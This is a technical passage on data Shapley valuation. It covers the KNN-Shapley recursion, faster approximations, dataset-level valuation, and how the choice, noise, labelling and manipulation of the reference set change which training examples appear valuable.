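A $K$-nearest-neighbour classifier has no training phase. To label a new photograph, it finds the $K$ most similar training examples and gives each label a probability equal to the share of those examples that have it. Jia and colleagues showed that for this model, one can compute exact data Shapley values by sorting the data instead of summing over subsets.

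For a single reference example, we number the training examples from 1 (nearest) to $n$ (farthest). Let $m_i$ be 1 if example $i$ has the same label as the reference example, and 0 otherwise. The score $V(S)$ is the number of matching labels among the $K$ nearest members of $S$, divided by $K$.

The derivation starts with the farthest example. It counts only if fewer than $K$ others have arrived before it. In a random order it is equally likely to have 0, 1, and so on up to $n-1$ predecessors, so (with $n \ge K$) this happens with probability $K/n$. It then adds $m_n/K$. Its value is the product:

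$$\phi_n = \frac{m_n}{n}$$

The other values follow from the differences between neighbours. Wang and Jia give the general identity for any two examples $i$ and $j$:

$$\phi_i - \phi_j = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S \cup \{j\})}{\binom{n-2}{|S|}}$$

Now let $j$ be $i+1$. No other example lies between the two in distance, so either one would take the same place in the queue when added to $S$. Swapping one for the other changes the score by $(m_i - m_{i+1})/K$ if $S$ contains fewer than $K$ examples that are nearer, and by nothing otherwise. There are $i-1$ nearer examples in all. Under the weights in the identity, the number of them in $S$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $i-1$, so the probability that it is below $K$ is $\min(K,i)/i$. This gives the recursion:

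$$\phi_i = \phi_{i+1} + \frac{m_i - m_{i+1}}{K} \cdot \frac{\min(K, i)}{i}$$

Suppose that $K = 1$ and there are three training examples, whose labels match, do not match, and match, from nearest to farthest. Working inwards:

$$\phi_3 = \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{2} = -\tfrac{1}{6}, \qquad \phi_1 = -\tfrac{1}{6} + 1 = \tfrac{5}{6}$$

The values sum to 1, which is the score with all three examples minus the score with none. Averaging each example's contribution over the six possible orders gives the same values. The farthest example adds 1 when it arrives first, which happens in two of the six orders. The mismatched example lowers the score only in the order 3, 2, 1, where it displaces a correct neighbour. The nearest example adds 1 in every order except 3, 1, 2. Leave-one-out would give values of 1, 0 and 0, from nearest to farthest, and so would not reveal the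 bad label.

Sorting the training examples by distance takes on the order of $n \log n$ operations, and the recursion then needs one short step per example. Because Shapley values are additive, the user can repeat this for each example in the reference set and average the results. The lesion data would need 400 sorts of a list of 1,155 images, which a laptop can easily handle. Jia and colleagues ran the method on up to 10 million points and found it up to a thousand times faster than Monte Carlo sampling. Using hashing to look up only the closest neighbours made it a further 4.6 times faster on 10 million Flickr photographs, although exact calculation was better when the permitted error was small. *Threshold KNN-Shapley* (2023) avoids sorting by using all neighbours within a fixed distance, so the time grows only in proportion to $n$.

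The scoring rule behind the recursion divides by $K$ even when the subset has fewer than $K$ examples. If $K = 5$ and the subset holds a single matching example, the score is 0.2, but a real classifier with that one example would give its label a probability of 1. Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*, instead divide by the number of neighbours present and score the empty set as a random guess. This takes no more computation, and it detected mislabelled examples better on most datasets. With two classes, the three values above become 2/3, −1/3 and 1/6, which sum to the improvement over guessing. This is another case where the treatment of tiny subsets changes the values without changing the final model.

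### Nearest neighbours as a stand-in for a network

*Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2024) cites studies that call KNN-Shapley the "most practical technique for effectively evaluating large-scale data". But the model of interest is usually another kind of model, often a neural network. Wu and colleagues use a pretrained network to turn each image into a list of features (an embedding), measure distances between embeddings, and apply the recursion. This gives exact values for the KNN model rather than for the model of interest.

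A training example can affect any of a neural network's predictions, because they all share the same parameters. In the nearest-neighbour model, it affects only the reference examples for which it can be one of the nearest neighbours. The embedding is fixed in advance, so an example gets no credit for helping a network to learn useful features. Wu and colleagues add that the embedding should be learned from different data, since otherwise the training examples would have shaped the distances that determine their values. Nearest neighbours and logistic regression often ranked the UK health centres quite differently, which shows how much the values can depend on the model.

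Wu and colleagues tested whether the values are useful, which is a separate question from whether they match the network's values. On mislabelled clothing images, KNN-Shapley found the bad labels sooner than truncated Monte Carlo, Gradient Shapley or leave-one-out. On census records, where the task was to discard data without losing accuracy, the two Monte Carlo methods did slightly better. Which of five pretrained networks they used made little difference. I expect label errors to be the easy case, since a shirt labelled as a T-shirt and surrounded by correctly labelled shirts stands out in almost any reasonable feature space. Good results there are therefore weak evidence that the rest of the ranking, which a payment scheme would depend on, is right.

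### Learning to predict the values

More recent work tries to keep the original model and train it fewer times. *Fast-DataShapley* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network, the explainer, which takes a new picture and a label and outputs one value for every training example. Each value measures how much that example raised the model's confidence in the label, so the new picture serves as a reference set of one picture.

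The explainer can learn without ever seeing a correct Shapley value, because the values are also the solution to a least-squares problem. They are the numbers $\phi_i$ that minimise

$$\sum_{S} w(S) \left( V(S) - V(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i \right)^2, \qquad w(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

over all subsets except the empty and the full one, with the condition that they add up to $V(D) - V(\emptyset)$. Sun and colleagues repeatedly draw a picture, a label and a subset, train the original model on the subset, and adjust the explainer to reduce the squared error. Once that is done, valuing the data for another picture takes a single run of the explainer.

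Preparing the explainer took 2,353 seconds on MNIST and 4,324 on CIFAR-10, two standard image collections. This was about seven times faster than Ghorbani and Zou's method, which took 15,731 and 33,228 seconds. (FreeShap, which replaces retraining with a kernel approximation, was faster than the explainer, at 1,628 and 3,173 seconds.) A variant that also treats each class of training images as a single player, and trains the models only briefly, took 183 and 259 seconds.

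These times are for 100 training images. Sun and colleagues kept the dataset that small because the computation needed to train the explainer grows exponentially with the number of images. The explainer also has one output per training image, so it has to be retrained from scratch if the training set changes.

The error is unknown because they did not compare the values with exact ones. Instead, they removed the highest-valued 10% of the training images and measured how much worse the predictions became. On MNIST the loss rose to 4.01 with the explainer's values, compared with 0.50 with Ghorbani and Zou's. But this comparison favors the explainer, because its values were specific to each test picture, while Ghorbani and Zou's were averages over the whole test set. The training images that matter most for a picture of a seven are mostly sevens, and an average over all ten digits can't identify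 those.

Their theoretical bounds don't guarantee accurate values either. If brief training changes each score by less than $\varepsilon$, each value changes by at most $2\varepsilon$. With 100 images and a score between 0 and 1, the average value is at most 0.01. If the scores are off by 0.05, the bound allows an error of 0.1 in each value, at least ten times the average. The bound for grouping assumes that the groups don't interact, which rules out redundancy between them.

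### Local Shapley

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Local Shapley* that most training data has little influence on any one prediction. For each reference example, they choose a support set of training examples likely to be relevant given the model's structure. In a decision tree, these are the examples that reach the same branch just above the final leaf. In a graph neural network, which makes predictions about linked items, they are the items within two links. The method gives all other training examples a value of zero and applies the Shapley formula only to subsets of the support set.

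Yang and colleagues also reduce computation by training only one model on each subset and reusing it. Support sets overlap, so the same subset comes up for many reference examples. For larger support sets, they sample subsets at random and reuse the models in the same way. The table gives the running times in seconds for this sampled version and for two Monte Carlo methods that use all the data.

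| Model | Monte Carlo | Truncated Monte Carlo | Local Shapley | Models trained by Local Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted nearest neighbours | 212,408 | 8,085 | 88 | 0.9 million |
| Decision tree | 1,446 | 250 | 111 | 0.2 million |
| Support vector machine | 101,903 | 2,790 | 251 | 0.4 million |
| Graph neural network | 200,860 | 122,264 | 7,241 | 1.7 million |

The speed-up over truncated Monte Carlo, the fairer baseline, ranges from about 2 times for the tree to about 90 times for nearest neighbours. The graph network still needed 1.7 million training runs. These took only two hours on eight graphics processors because the network had just two layers, and that many runs would not be feasible with a large model.

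The correlation between the local values and the full Monte Carlo values ranged from 0.516 to 0.839, with the highest figure for nearest neighbours. There, enlarging the support set from 1 example to 20 raised it from 0.443 to 0.901. Some of the disagreement may be noise in the Monte Carlo values, since Yang and colleagues stopped sampling once the estimates were changing by less than 5% on average. (A method that follows a single training run was quicker on the graph network but agreed less well.)

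The rest of the disagreement comes from leaving out examples outside the support set, which Yang and colleagues take to be the $2K$ nearest neighbours. In the case with $K = 1$, these are the first two examples, and the local values are 1, 0 and 0, where the exact ones are 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3. The third example doesn't affect the prediction when all three are present, but it does in small subsets, and the mismatched example does harm only when it displaces the third. Leaving out the third can therefore give the same values as leave-one-out. Yang and colleagues prove that the error for an example inside the support set is at most half the total effect that outside examples can have on its marginal contributions, because each outside example comes before it in half of all orders. The bound doesn't cover examples outside the support set, which get zero whatever their true value.

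For deep networks, they propose using the nearest neighbours in the network's own embedding. They acknowledge that distant examples may also matter through the shared parameters, which would require a larger support set.

### Whole datasets as players

Valuing groups of examples instead of single examples reduces the number of players and leaves the rest of the procedure unchanged. Ghorbani and Zou trained a model on 60,000 patient records to predict readmission to hospital, and sorted the patients into 146 groups by age, gender and race. Each random order then had 146 steps instead of 60,000.

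The value of a dataset can, however, differ from the sum of the values of its points. *DU-Shapley* (Garrido-Lucero, Heymann and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three owners. The first holds a point $x_1$, the second holds $x_2$, and the third holds two copies of $x_2$. The score is 1 if the pooled data includes both kinds of point and 0 otherwise. When the owners are the players, the first gets 2/3 and the others get 1/6 each, as in the example of the landlord and the two peasants. Valuing the four points separately and adding up each owner's points gives 3/4, 1/12 and 1/6, so the third owner gets twice as much as the second for a duplicate that doesn't affect the score.

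Twenty owners still have about a million coalitions. DU-Shapley avoids going through them by replacing coalitions of owners with random samples from their pooled data. For $I$ owners, the estimated value of owner $i$ is

$$\psi_i = \frac{1}{I} \sum_{k=0}^{I-1} \left[ V(D^{(k)} \cup D_i) - V(D^{(k)}) \right]$$

where $D_i$ is the owner's dataset and $D^{(k)}$ is a random sample of the other owners' data, as large as $k$ datasets of average size. This takes $I$ terms per owner. Garrido-Lucero and colleagues had exact values to compare with, because they kept the number of owners to 10 or 20 and the training very short. On Californian house prices with 20 owners, the mean squared error was 0.003, against 0.02 for Monte Carlo with the same budget. The method does worse when some owners have far more data than others. Mixing everybody's data also hides the fact that two particular owners hold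 nearly the same records.

*An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens as the number of owners, $I$, grows. An owner's value shrinks roughly in proportion to $\log I / I$, so an estimate must become more precise to keep the same percentage error. In the paper's worst-case analysis, plain Monte Carlo needs the number of random orders to grow faster than $I^2/(\log I)^2$ for its percentage error to vanish, while DU-Shapley's percentage error vanishes with its usual $I$ terms. These results assume that the other owners are independent draws from one population and that the score varies smoothly with the mix of data. Tamine and colleagues note that scores from complex training procedures may not fit the second assumption.

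## How does the choice of reference set change the values?

The utility function $V(S)$ depends on the reference set as well as on the training data, and additivity makes it easy to work out how. Most scores are averages over the reference examples. Accuracy, for instance, averages a score that is 1 where the model is right and 0 where it is wrong. If there are $m$ reference examples and $V_j(S)$ is the score on example $j$ alone, then

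$$V(S) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} V_j(S) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \phi_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \Phi_{ij}$$

Here $\Phi_{ij}$ is the value that training example $i$ would have if $j$ were the only reference example. (A few scores don't split up like this. One is F1, a ratio that combines two kinds of error. Its Shapley values exist, but they aren't averages over the reference examples.)

### The training-by-reference matrix

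The numbers $\Phi_{ij}$ form a matrix with one row for each training example and one column for each reference example. In *Towards Algorithmic Fairness by means of Instance-level Data Re-weighting*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver (2023) base their method, FairShap, on this matrix. Each row contains the effects of one training example on all the reference examples, and its mean is that training example's data Shapley value. Each column divides the credit for one prediction among the training examples, and by efficiency its entries sum to $V_j(D) - V_j(\emptyset)$. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver write that the model's accuracy on a reference example is the mean of its column, but their efficiency equation implies that the accuracy is the column's sum.

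The nearest-neighbour case with $K = 1$ had three training examples and one reference example. Suppose the reference example and the first and third training examples belong to class A, and the second training example belongs to class B. Now suppose we add a second reference example, from class B, whose nearest neighbour is the second training example.

| Training example | Reference 1 (class A) | Reference 2 (class B) | Value |
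|---|---|---|---|
| First (class A) | 5/6 | 0 | 5/12 |
| Second (class B) | −1/6 | 1 | 5/12 |
| Third (class A) | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With only the first reference example, the second training example had a negative value and looked like a labelling error. With both reference examples, it tied for the highest value. The tied values don't show that the first two training examples are useful for different things, which is why the selection method in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* treats the reference examples separately instead of averaging over them.

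The matrix takes little extra computation. The nearest-neighbour recursion already produces it one column at a time. A Monte Carlo method has to record which reference examples each model gets right, instead of only the total, but it trains no extra models. For the lesion images, the matrix would have 1,155 rows and 400 columns, or 462,000 numbers.

### The mix of reference examples

Suppose that a lesion classifier has to handle two types of picture: type A, taken through a dermatoscope, and type B, taken with a phone. One training image is worth +0.03 for reference examples of type A and −0.01 for those of type B. If a share $p$ of the reference set is type A, the image's value is

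$$0.03p - 0.01(1-p) = 0.04p - 0.01$$

With 90% dermatoscope pictures, the value is +0.026. With 10%, it is −0.006, and somebody who drops the images with negative values would delete it. The sign changes at 25%. Neither answer is wrong, since the first suits a dermatology clinic and the second suits a phone app. Choosing the mix of reference examples therefore amounts to deciding what the model is for. (It also gives the person who chooses them some power over what other people's data appears to be worth.)

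Ghorbani and Zou valued their web images against a balanced set of 400 expert pictures from HAM10000. About two thirds of the pictures in that collection show ordinary moles, and about 1% show the rarest of the seven lesion types. In the balanced set, each type counts for a seventh, so a web image that helps with the rarest lesion gets a far higher value than it would with a random sample from the collection.

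Anyone who has the matrix can try a different mix of reference examples without training more models, by averaging the columns within each type and weighting the averages. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver use class and group averages. A training example's contribution to the true positive rate, the share of positive cases that the model classifies correctly, is the mean of its row over the positive reference examples. Taking this mean separately for men and for women, and subtracting one from the other, gives the example's contribution to the gap between their true positive rates.

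### Class and group balance

In a nearest-neighbour model with two classes, nearly every training example has mixed effects like those of the lesion image. When a training example joins a subset, it can become a neighbour of a reference example only by filling an empty place or pushing out a more distant neighbour. The score on that reference example therefore can't fall if the two labels match, and can't rise if they differ. So each training example helps the reference examples of its own class and harms, or at best doesn't affect, those of the other class. Whether its value is positive depends partly on how common its class is in the reference set.

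A reference set with the same class imbalance as the training data puts rare classes at a disadvantage. In *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards*, Naggita and LaChance (2025) valued records of climate simulations, of which 91.3% had run successfully and the rest had crashed. With a reference set in those proportions, a training example from the crashed class has a positive value only if its average benefit to crashed reference examples is more than 10.5 times its average harm to successful ones. With a balanced reference set, the benefit only has to exceed the harm.

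Ghorbani and Zou's two methods, truncated Monte Carlo and Gradient Shapley, both gave lower values to the crashed simulations, so removing the lowest-valued examples made this rare class even rarer. Naggita and LaChance looked for the same effect in nine tabular datasets and found that dropping the lowest-valued 20% worsened class balance in most of them. They compared valuation methods rather than reference sets, so their results don't show how much a balanced reference set would have helped.

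Low values can be concentrated in some classes even when the training set is balanced and the reference set comes from the same collection. In one demonstration with handwritten digits, the training set had about 160 examples of each digit, and the reference set was another 400 examples from the same collection. The digits 3, 4, 5 and 6 were still overrepresented among the fifth of the training examples with the lowest Gradient Shapley values. Some classes are harder to tell apart, and training examples from one do more harm to predictions for the others.

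Another option is to change the score. *CS-Shapley* (2022) separates an example's effect on its own class from its effect on the other classes. On the climate data, its values had similar distributions in the two classes, and class balance stayed fairly steady as Naggita and LaChance removed the highest- or lowest-valued examples.

Balancing the classes doesn't balance the groups of people within them. In data on contraceptive choice, women with many children were a small group and often received lower truncated Monte Carlo values. In German credit records, dropping low-valued examples tended to reduce the share of women. Naggita and LaChance found that class-wise values could also differ sharply between groups. In 2019, Ghorbani and Zou had also found lower values for racial minorities in their hospital readmission data.

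A low value may mean that the records are less informative, or only that few people in the reference set resemble those patients. Comparing the rows of the matrix group by group would help separate the two explanations. Naggita and LaChance propose that any published set of data values come with a short document describing the reference data, valuation method, learning algorithm and preprocessing.

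### Inside or outside the training data

The easiest way to get a reference set is to split it off from the available data. In their tabular experiments, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver used 70% of each dataset for training, 15% as the reference set and 15% for the final test. They stratified the split so that every part had the same proportions of each group and label. Stratifying prevents chance differences between the parts, but it also copies the imbalance of the original data into the reference set. Of the 1,000 people in the German credit data, 109 are women with bad credit, so a reference set of 150 contains about 16 of them, and any value that concerns this group depends on those 16 people.

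A reference set from the same source as the training data also can't reveal problems that affect the whole source. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver trained a network to classify people's sex from photographs, using three collections of faces. LFWA and CelebA are large but unrepresentative, while FairFace was designed to be balanced by race, gender and age. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

| Trained on | Tested on LFWA | Tested on CelebA | Tested on FairFace |
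|---|---|---|---|
| LFWA | 96.6 | 98.3 | 77.2 |
| CelebA | 96.9 | 98.2 | 76.1 |
| FairFace | 95.7 | 96.7 | 90.9 |

The model would make very few mistakes on a reference set split off from LFWA. That set would contain few faces like those the model gets wrong in FairFace, so a training photograph that helped with such faces would get little credit for it. Using CelebA as the reference set for LFWA would not help either, even though it is a separate collection. An outside reference set is useful only if it resembles the data the model will be used on.

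Such data can be expensive to label. *Data Valuation using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a method that isn't based on Shapley values but also needs reference examples from the target distribution and, depending on the task, labels without errors.

### The size of the reference set

A value is an average over the reference examples, so its sampling error shrinks with the square root of their number. If 30% of the pictures the model will be used on come from a dermatoscope, the correct value of the earlier lesion image is +0.002. A random sample of 20 reference pictures contains fewer than five dermatoscope pictures about 24% of the time, which makes the value negative. With 400 reference pictures, the value is negative only about 1% of the time. Values far from zero are much less likely to change sign with the sample.

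Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver tested how the size of the reference set affects the final model. They split each of three datasets into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, and used between 5% and 100% of the validation data as the reference set. For each size, they computed FairShap's training weights, trained a classifier with them and measured its accuracy and fairness on the test data, repeating the procedure ten times. Average accuracy and fairness stayed stable across sizes, and the variance fell as the reference set grew.

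The stable averages are only partly reassuring, because somebody who applies the method has one reference set and gets one draw. The smallest sets also differed greatly in size:

| Dataset | Records | 5% of the validation part | 100% of the validation part |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 10 | 200 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 5,278 | about 53 | about 1,056 |
| Adult Income | 48,842 | about 490 | about 9,770 |

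Only the German data is a real test of a tiny reference set. The experiment also measured the final classifiers' performance, not the values, so individual values may have changed a lot while the classifiers performed about equally well.

Finding gross errors seems to take few reference examples. *Data Valuation using Reinforcement Learning* added 20% noise to the training examples of three datasets and detected the corrupted ones reasonably well with 100 to 400 reference examples. On the Adult data, 10 were enough. A badly corrupted example probably hurts most predictions, so almost any reference example will reveal it.

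Choosing a small part of a large pool is riskier. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *DAVED*, consider a buyer who can afford only some of the data on offer and picks it using a labelled reference set. With a single reference example, the buyer would end up with training data that resembles that one example and may be useless for anything else. For linear regression with $d$ input variables, Lu and colleagues prove that choosing the subset with the lowest error on $n_{\text{ref}}$ reference examples can, in the worst case, lead to an excess error of the order of

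$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n_{\text{ref}}}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the outputs. The excess is relative to the best possible choice of data. A buyer who ignored the data on offer and trained on the reference examples alone would get an error of the same order.

The theorem is about a buyer who finds the best subset for the reference examples. Ranking single examples by Shapley value is a cruder search, so it has less freedom to fit the quirks of the reference set. But Lu and colleagues also ran simulations with 1,000 data points for sale and more than 100 buyers, and valuation methods that used a reference set overfitted when it was small or the data had many variables. Some did worse than choosing at random. (Lu and colleagues were proposing a rival method that needs no labelled reference set.)

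Their result doesn't necessarily conflict with FairShap's stable averages. Re-weighting keeps all the training data, so poor weights do less damage than a poor choice of a few examples. The three FairShap datasets also had only 10 to 18 input variables each.

Overfitting of this kind shows up only on a separate test set, so Ghorbani and Zou used different groups of 1,000 patients for training, valuing and testing in their cancer predictions. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver point out, however, that some earlier work on fairness computed weights or decision thresholds on the test set, so its results aren't comparable with their own.

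In the demonstration with handwritten digits, Naggita and LaChance used the same 400 examples to value the training data and to test the result. This should have made the method look better, but accuracy still fell when they removed the lowest-valued fifth of the training data. They advise against using those values to select data.

### Wrong labels in the reference set

With two classes, the effect of a wrong reference label is easy to calculate. Every model that classifies the example correctly now counts as wrong, and the reverse. The score $V_j$ becomes $1 - V_j$, so every number in that column of the matrix changes sign. If a share $q$ of the reference labels is wrong at random, the expected value of training example $i$ becomes

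$$(1-q)\,\phi_i - q\,\phi_i = (1-2q)\,\phi_i$$

If 10% of the reference set's labels are wrong at random, all the values shrink to 80% of their size on average, and their expected order stays the same. Random errors therefore do limited harm, although sampling noise can reorder the shrunken values more easily.

Systematic errors are worse. If whoever labelled the reference pictures mistook one kind of melanoma for a mole, only the columns for those pictures would have the wrong sign. Training images with the same mistake would gain value, and correctly labelled images of that melanoma would lose it. A larger reference set from the same labeller would make the values more precise but wouldn't correct them.

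### Noise in the reference inputs

Noise in the inputs can also shrink the values. Shen, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, added random Gaussian noise to the features of the reference examples and left their labels and the training data unchanged. They computed KNN-Shapley values with $K = 5$ on seven two-class datasets, one artificial and two-dimensional and six real: speech sounds, spatial data, a political survey, computer activity, newsgroup posts and credit card defaults. As the noise increased, the average value fell, the values moved closer together around zero, and fewer of them were positive.

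The values add up to $V(D) - V(\emptyset)$ (the efficiency property), so their average must fall if the classifier does worse on the reference set, as one would expect with noisy inputs. A fall in the number of positive values is not necessarily bad either. *On the Inflation of KNN-Shapley Value* (2024) found that some mislabelled training examples have positive values and some correctly labelled ones do not, so zero does not reliably separate the two groups even when the reference set is clean.

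Shen and colleagues describe the noise as an "in-distribution" change and the resulting shift in values as a distortion. Whether the shift is a distortion depends on the inputs the model will receive in use. If they will be noisy, perhaps because they come from a cheap sensor, then a noisy reference set gives the right values. The values are distorted if the real inputs will be clean, for example when somebody has added noise to the reference data to protect people's privacy, a case Shen and colleagues have in mind.

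They trace the shift to changes in which training examples are nearest to each reference example. The effect depends on how close the reference example is to the boundary between the classes, which they judge by how mixed the labels of its five nearest training examples are. Near the boundary, a small movement can replace neighbours of one class with neighbours of the other. Positive and negative contributions then tend to cancel, and the values bunch together. Far from the boundary, the prediction stays the same, but the order of the neighbours changes and the credit is less concentrated.

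Shen and colleagues first tried this with one reference example at a time. The spread of the values fell sharply if the example was near the boundary and hardly changed if it was not. The number of positive values didn't change in either case, because with one reference example and two classes, the sign of a KNN-Shapley value depends only on whether the labels match, and the noise didn't affect the labels.

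With two reference examples, the number of positive values fell by about 700 when both were far from the boundary, and by about 500 and 300 in the other two pairings. The two examples must have had different labels, since otherwise the number could not have changed. Shen and colleagues conclude that reference examples near the boundary cause most of the loss of spread, while those far from it cause most of the drop in the number of positive values. The pattern held at other noise levels, but it was tested with only one or two reference examples at a time.

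They also propose a correction. For each training example $i$, they average its row of the matrix separately over the boundary examples and the others, which gives two scores, $s_i^B$ and $s_i^N$. The corrected value is

$$\tilde s_i = \lambda\big[\mu_B + \alpha_B (s_i^B - \mu_B)\big] + (1-\lambda)\big[\mu_N + \alpha_N (s_i^N - \mu_N)\big] + b$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of boundary examples in the noisy reference set, and $\mu_B$ and $\mu_N$ are the averages of the two scores over all the training examples. The factors $\alpha_B$ and $\alpha_N$ stretch each score until its standard deviation matches the one from the clean reference set. The constant $b$ then shifts all the values until the same share is positive as with the clean set.

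On all seven datasets, the corrected values were much closer to the clean ones in spread and in the number of positive values. But the correction uses the clean spread and the clean share of positive values as its targets, so this agreement is almost automatic and doesn't show that each training example got the right value. As an extreme case, suppose three examples have clean values of 0.04, 0.01 and −0.02, and noise changes these to 0, 0.01 and 0.02. Tripling the spread and shifting the values until two of the three are positive would restore both statistics, but the best example would still rank last and the worst first.

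The shift by $b$ never affects the ranking, and the stretching affects it only by changing the relative weight of the two scores. If $\alpha_B$ and $\alpha_N$ are equal, the corrected ranking matches the noisy one. A better test would be the rank correlation between the corrected and the clean values, or the accuracy of a model trained on the examples with the highest corrected values, but Shen and colleagues report neither.

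The correction also needs two standard deviations and a share of positive values, all computed from the clean matrix. Anyone who can compute these already has the clean values and doesn't need to correct the noisy ones. The correction would be more useful if the three numbers could come from a similar dataset with a clean reference set, but Shen and colleagues did not try this.

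## What if the reference set is missing, unrepresentative or chosen by an interested party?

Whoever values a dataset has to choose a reference set, a score and a learning algorithm, and may also be the one paying for the data. For most of these choices, there are several reasonable options. Diehl and Wilson argue that different options shift credit from one example to another, that the task often doesn't determine which option to use, and that a dishonest valuator can find the most profitable one with little extra computation.

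### Choices that the task leaves open

Diehl and Wilson collect the utility functions that fit the task equally well into an "ambiguity set". For any person or group in the data, they compare the best and worst outcomes across the set.

They study three such sets. The first contains very small subsets, whose scores affect the values but not the final model, as in the regression with 100 input variables. The valuator picks a minimum size and gives every smaller subset the score of an untrained model.

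The second covers rescalings of the score that keep all models in the same order. Mean squared error and its square root always agree on which of two models is better, so knowing which models someone prefers doesn't determine which of the two scores to use. But rescaling changes the marginal contributions, and so the Shapley values. In the case of $a$, $b$ and $c$, if the valuator scores models by the square root of the error rate instead of the error rate (both with a minus sign, so that higher is better), the order of the models stays the same, but $c$'s share of the credit rises from 42% to 46%.

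The third covers the relative cost of errors in two-class problems. The score is the net benefit,

$$\text{NB}(p) = T - \frac{p}{1-p}\,F$$

where $T$ is the true positive rate and $F$ is the false positive rate, the share of negative cases that the model wrongly flags. At $p = 0.5$ the two rates count equally, and at $p = 0.6$ the false positive rate counts one and a half times as much. People seldom know the true costs well enough to choose between such numbers.

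These sets are easy to search. A valuator who has saved the average scores for each subset size can recompute the values for every minimum size without training another model. For the error costs, two valuations are enough, one with $T$ as the score and one with $F$, because values are additive. A group's total value is then linear in $p/(1-p)$, so the best choice for the group is always at one end of the permitted range.

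Diehl and Wilson tested this on three classification and two regression datasets, with logistic and ridge regression. They varied the minimum size up to 10% of the data, compared mean squared error with its square root, and tried 100 values of $p$ between 0.5 and 0.6. They scaled the payouts so that the average was 1. On the credit dataset, the choice of minimum size could change the median person's payout by about 5, and some people's by up to 15. Randomly chosen groups of people could also gain as a whole.

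The median example's rank could also shift substantially under Shapley values, most of all when the minimum size changed. Changing the minimum size barely affected Banzhaf values, because they give small subsets almost no weight, but the other two changes affected them about as much as they affected Shapley values. The effect was smaller for someone who only wants to drop the worst 10% of the data, since between 2% and 5% of the examples could fall on either side of the cutoff.

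These figures probably overstate the effect somewhat, because each range is the gap between the highest and lowest of several estimates, and sampling noise widens that gap. Diehl and Wilson don't report how much the payouts vary when the utility function stays the same.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Validation Free and Replication Robust Volume-based Data Valuation*, found that the score given to the empty subset alone can cause a similar problem. They valued three datasets drawn from the same source, so each should get about a third of the credit. The first dataset's share was 0.346, 0.183 or 0.330, depending on which of three published or plausible methods they used to score a model with no data.

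### How much of this concerns the reference set?

Diehl and Wilson don't vary the reference set in any of their experiments. They say that the choice of reference set affects even leave-one-out values, and they call this sensitivity intrinsic to the task and unavoidable. They leave how to partition the data to later work.

Their third experiment nevertheless says something about reference sets. If a share $p$ of the reference examples is negative, the model's accuracy is

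$$(1-p)\,T + p\,(1-F) = (1-p)\left[T - \frac{p}{1-p}\,F\right] + p$$

The bracket is the net benefit. The constant $p$ cancels out of every marginal contribution, and the factor $1-p$ rescales all the values equally, so the ranks and the payouts are the same for both scores. Raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.6 therefore has the same effect as replacing a balanced reference set with one that is 60% negative. Few people would notice such a change.

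A dishonest valuator has even more freedom to skew the values if they can choose individual reference examples. They can add up a favoured group's rows in the training-by-reference matrix and keep the half of the columns with the highest totals. For the lesion images, that would leave 200 genuine, correctly labelled expert pictures, which would not look suspicious. A buyer who wants to pay less could keep the half with the lowest totals instead. Shen and colleagues, who found that noisy reference inputs shrink the values, also warn that participants in data markets may manipulate the validation procedure.

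Honest parties can also disagree about the reference set. Xu, Wu and colleagues valued three sets of used-car records against two reference sets with cars from different manufacturers. They also valued three sets of card payments against reference sets of large or small transactions. Leave-one-out values changed a great deal with the reference set. Shapley values changed less, which the researchers attribute to the averaging over subsets.

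### Rules, repetition and records

Fixing the rules before anyone has seen a value would stop the valuator from searching for favourable rules afterwards. Diehl and Wilson suggest agreement among the parties, regulatory standards for particular fields, or software that records where the utility function came from. They doubt that transparency is enough if the valuator can still choose the function freely. But an agreed rule is still one of many defensible ones, and a buyer who knows the data well may be able to guess in advance which rule will lead to a low price.

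Repeating the valuation shows how much the choice of reference set matters in a particular case. Diehl and Wilson's example to follow is a 2021 valuation of chest X-rays, which Tang and colleagues repeated with other network architectures and test sets. Diehl and Wilson think that others skip this step because it takes too much computation. But scoring each model on a second test set as it is trained adds little computation, while a second architecture takes as much as the original valuation.

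*On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) proposes a measure of how robust the ranking of examples is to changes in the utility function. When the choice is between several valid scores, its analysis covers a family of two-class metrics and some multiclass metrics, but not log loss or regression.

The third reply is a short document, called a DValCard, that Naggita and LaChance want published with any set of data values. To support their proposal, they measured how repairing missing entries before training affects the values. They introduced missing entries into their nine tabular datasets at rates of 1%, 10% and 30%, then repaired the tables in 12 ways, from dropping incomplete rows to predicting the entries with a random forest. The values changed even for records that needed no repair.

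In one comparison on the contraceptive data, Naggita and LaChance ranked the records by truncated Monte Carlo value twice, once after dropping the incomplete columns and once after filling the gaps with a common statistical method. Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.32, so about a third of all pairs of records swapped order. They describe such changes as statistically significant, but their test only shows that the two rankings are related. It can't separate the effect of the repair method from noise in the Monte Carlo estimates. Dropping columns also removes information from the model, so some change was expected.

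A DValCard has six sections: an introduction, a flowchart of where the valuation happens, the data under valuation, the method, the resulting values, and ethical issues with recommendations. The method section lists the algorithm, the score and the reference data. The sample card for the handwritten digits also reports that the valuation took about 24 hours on a laptop.

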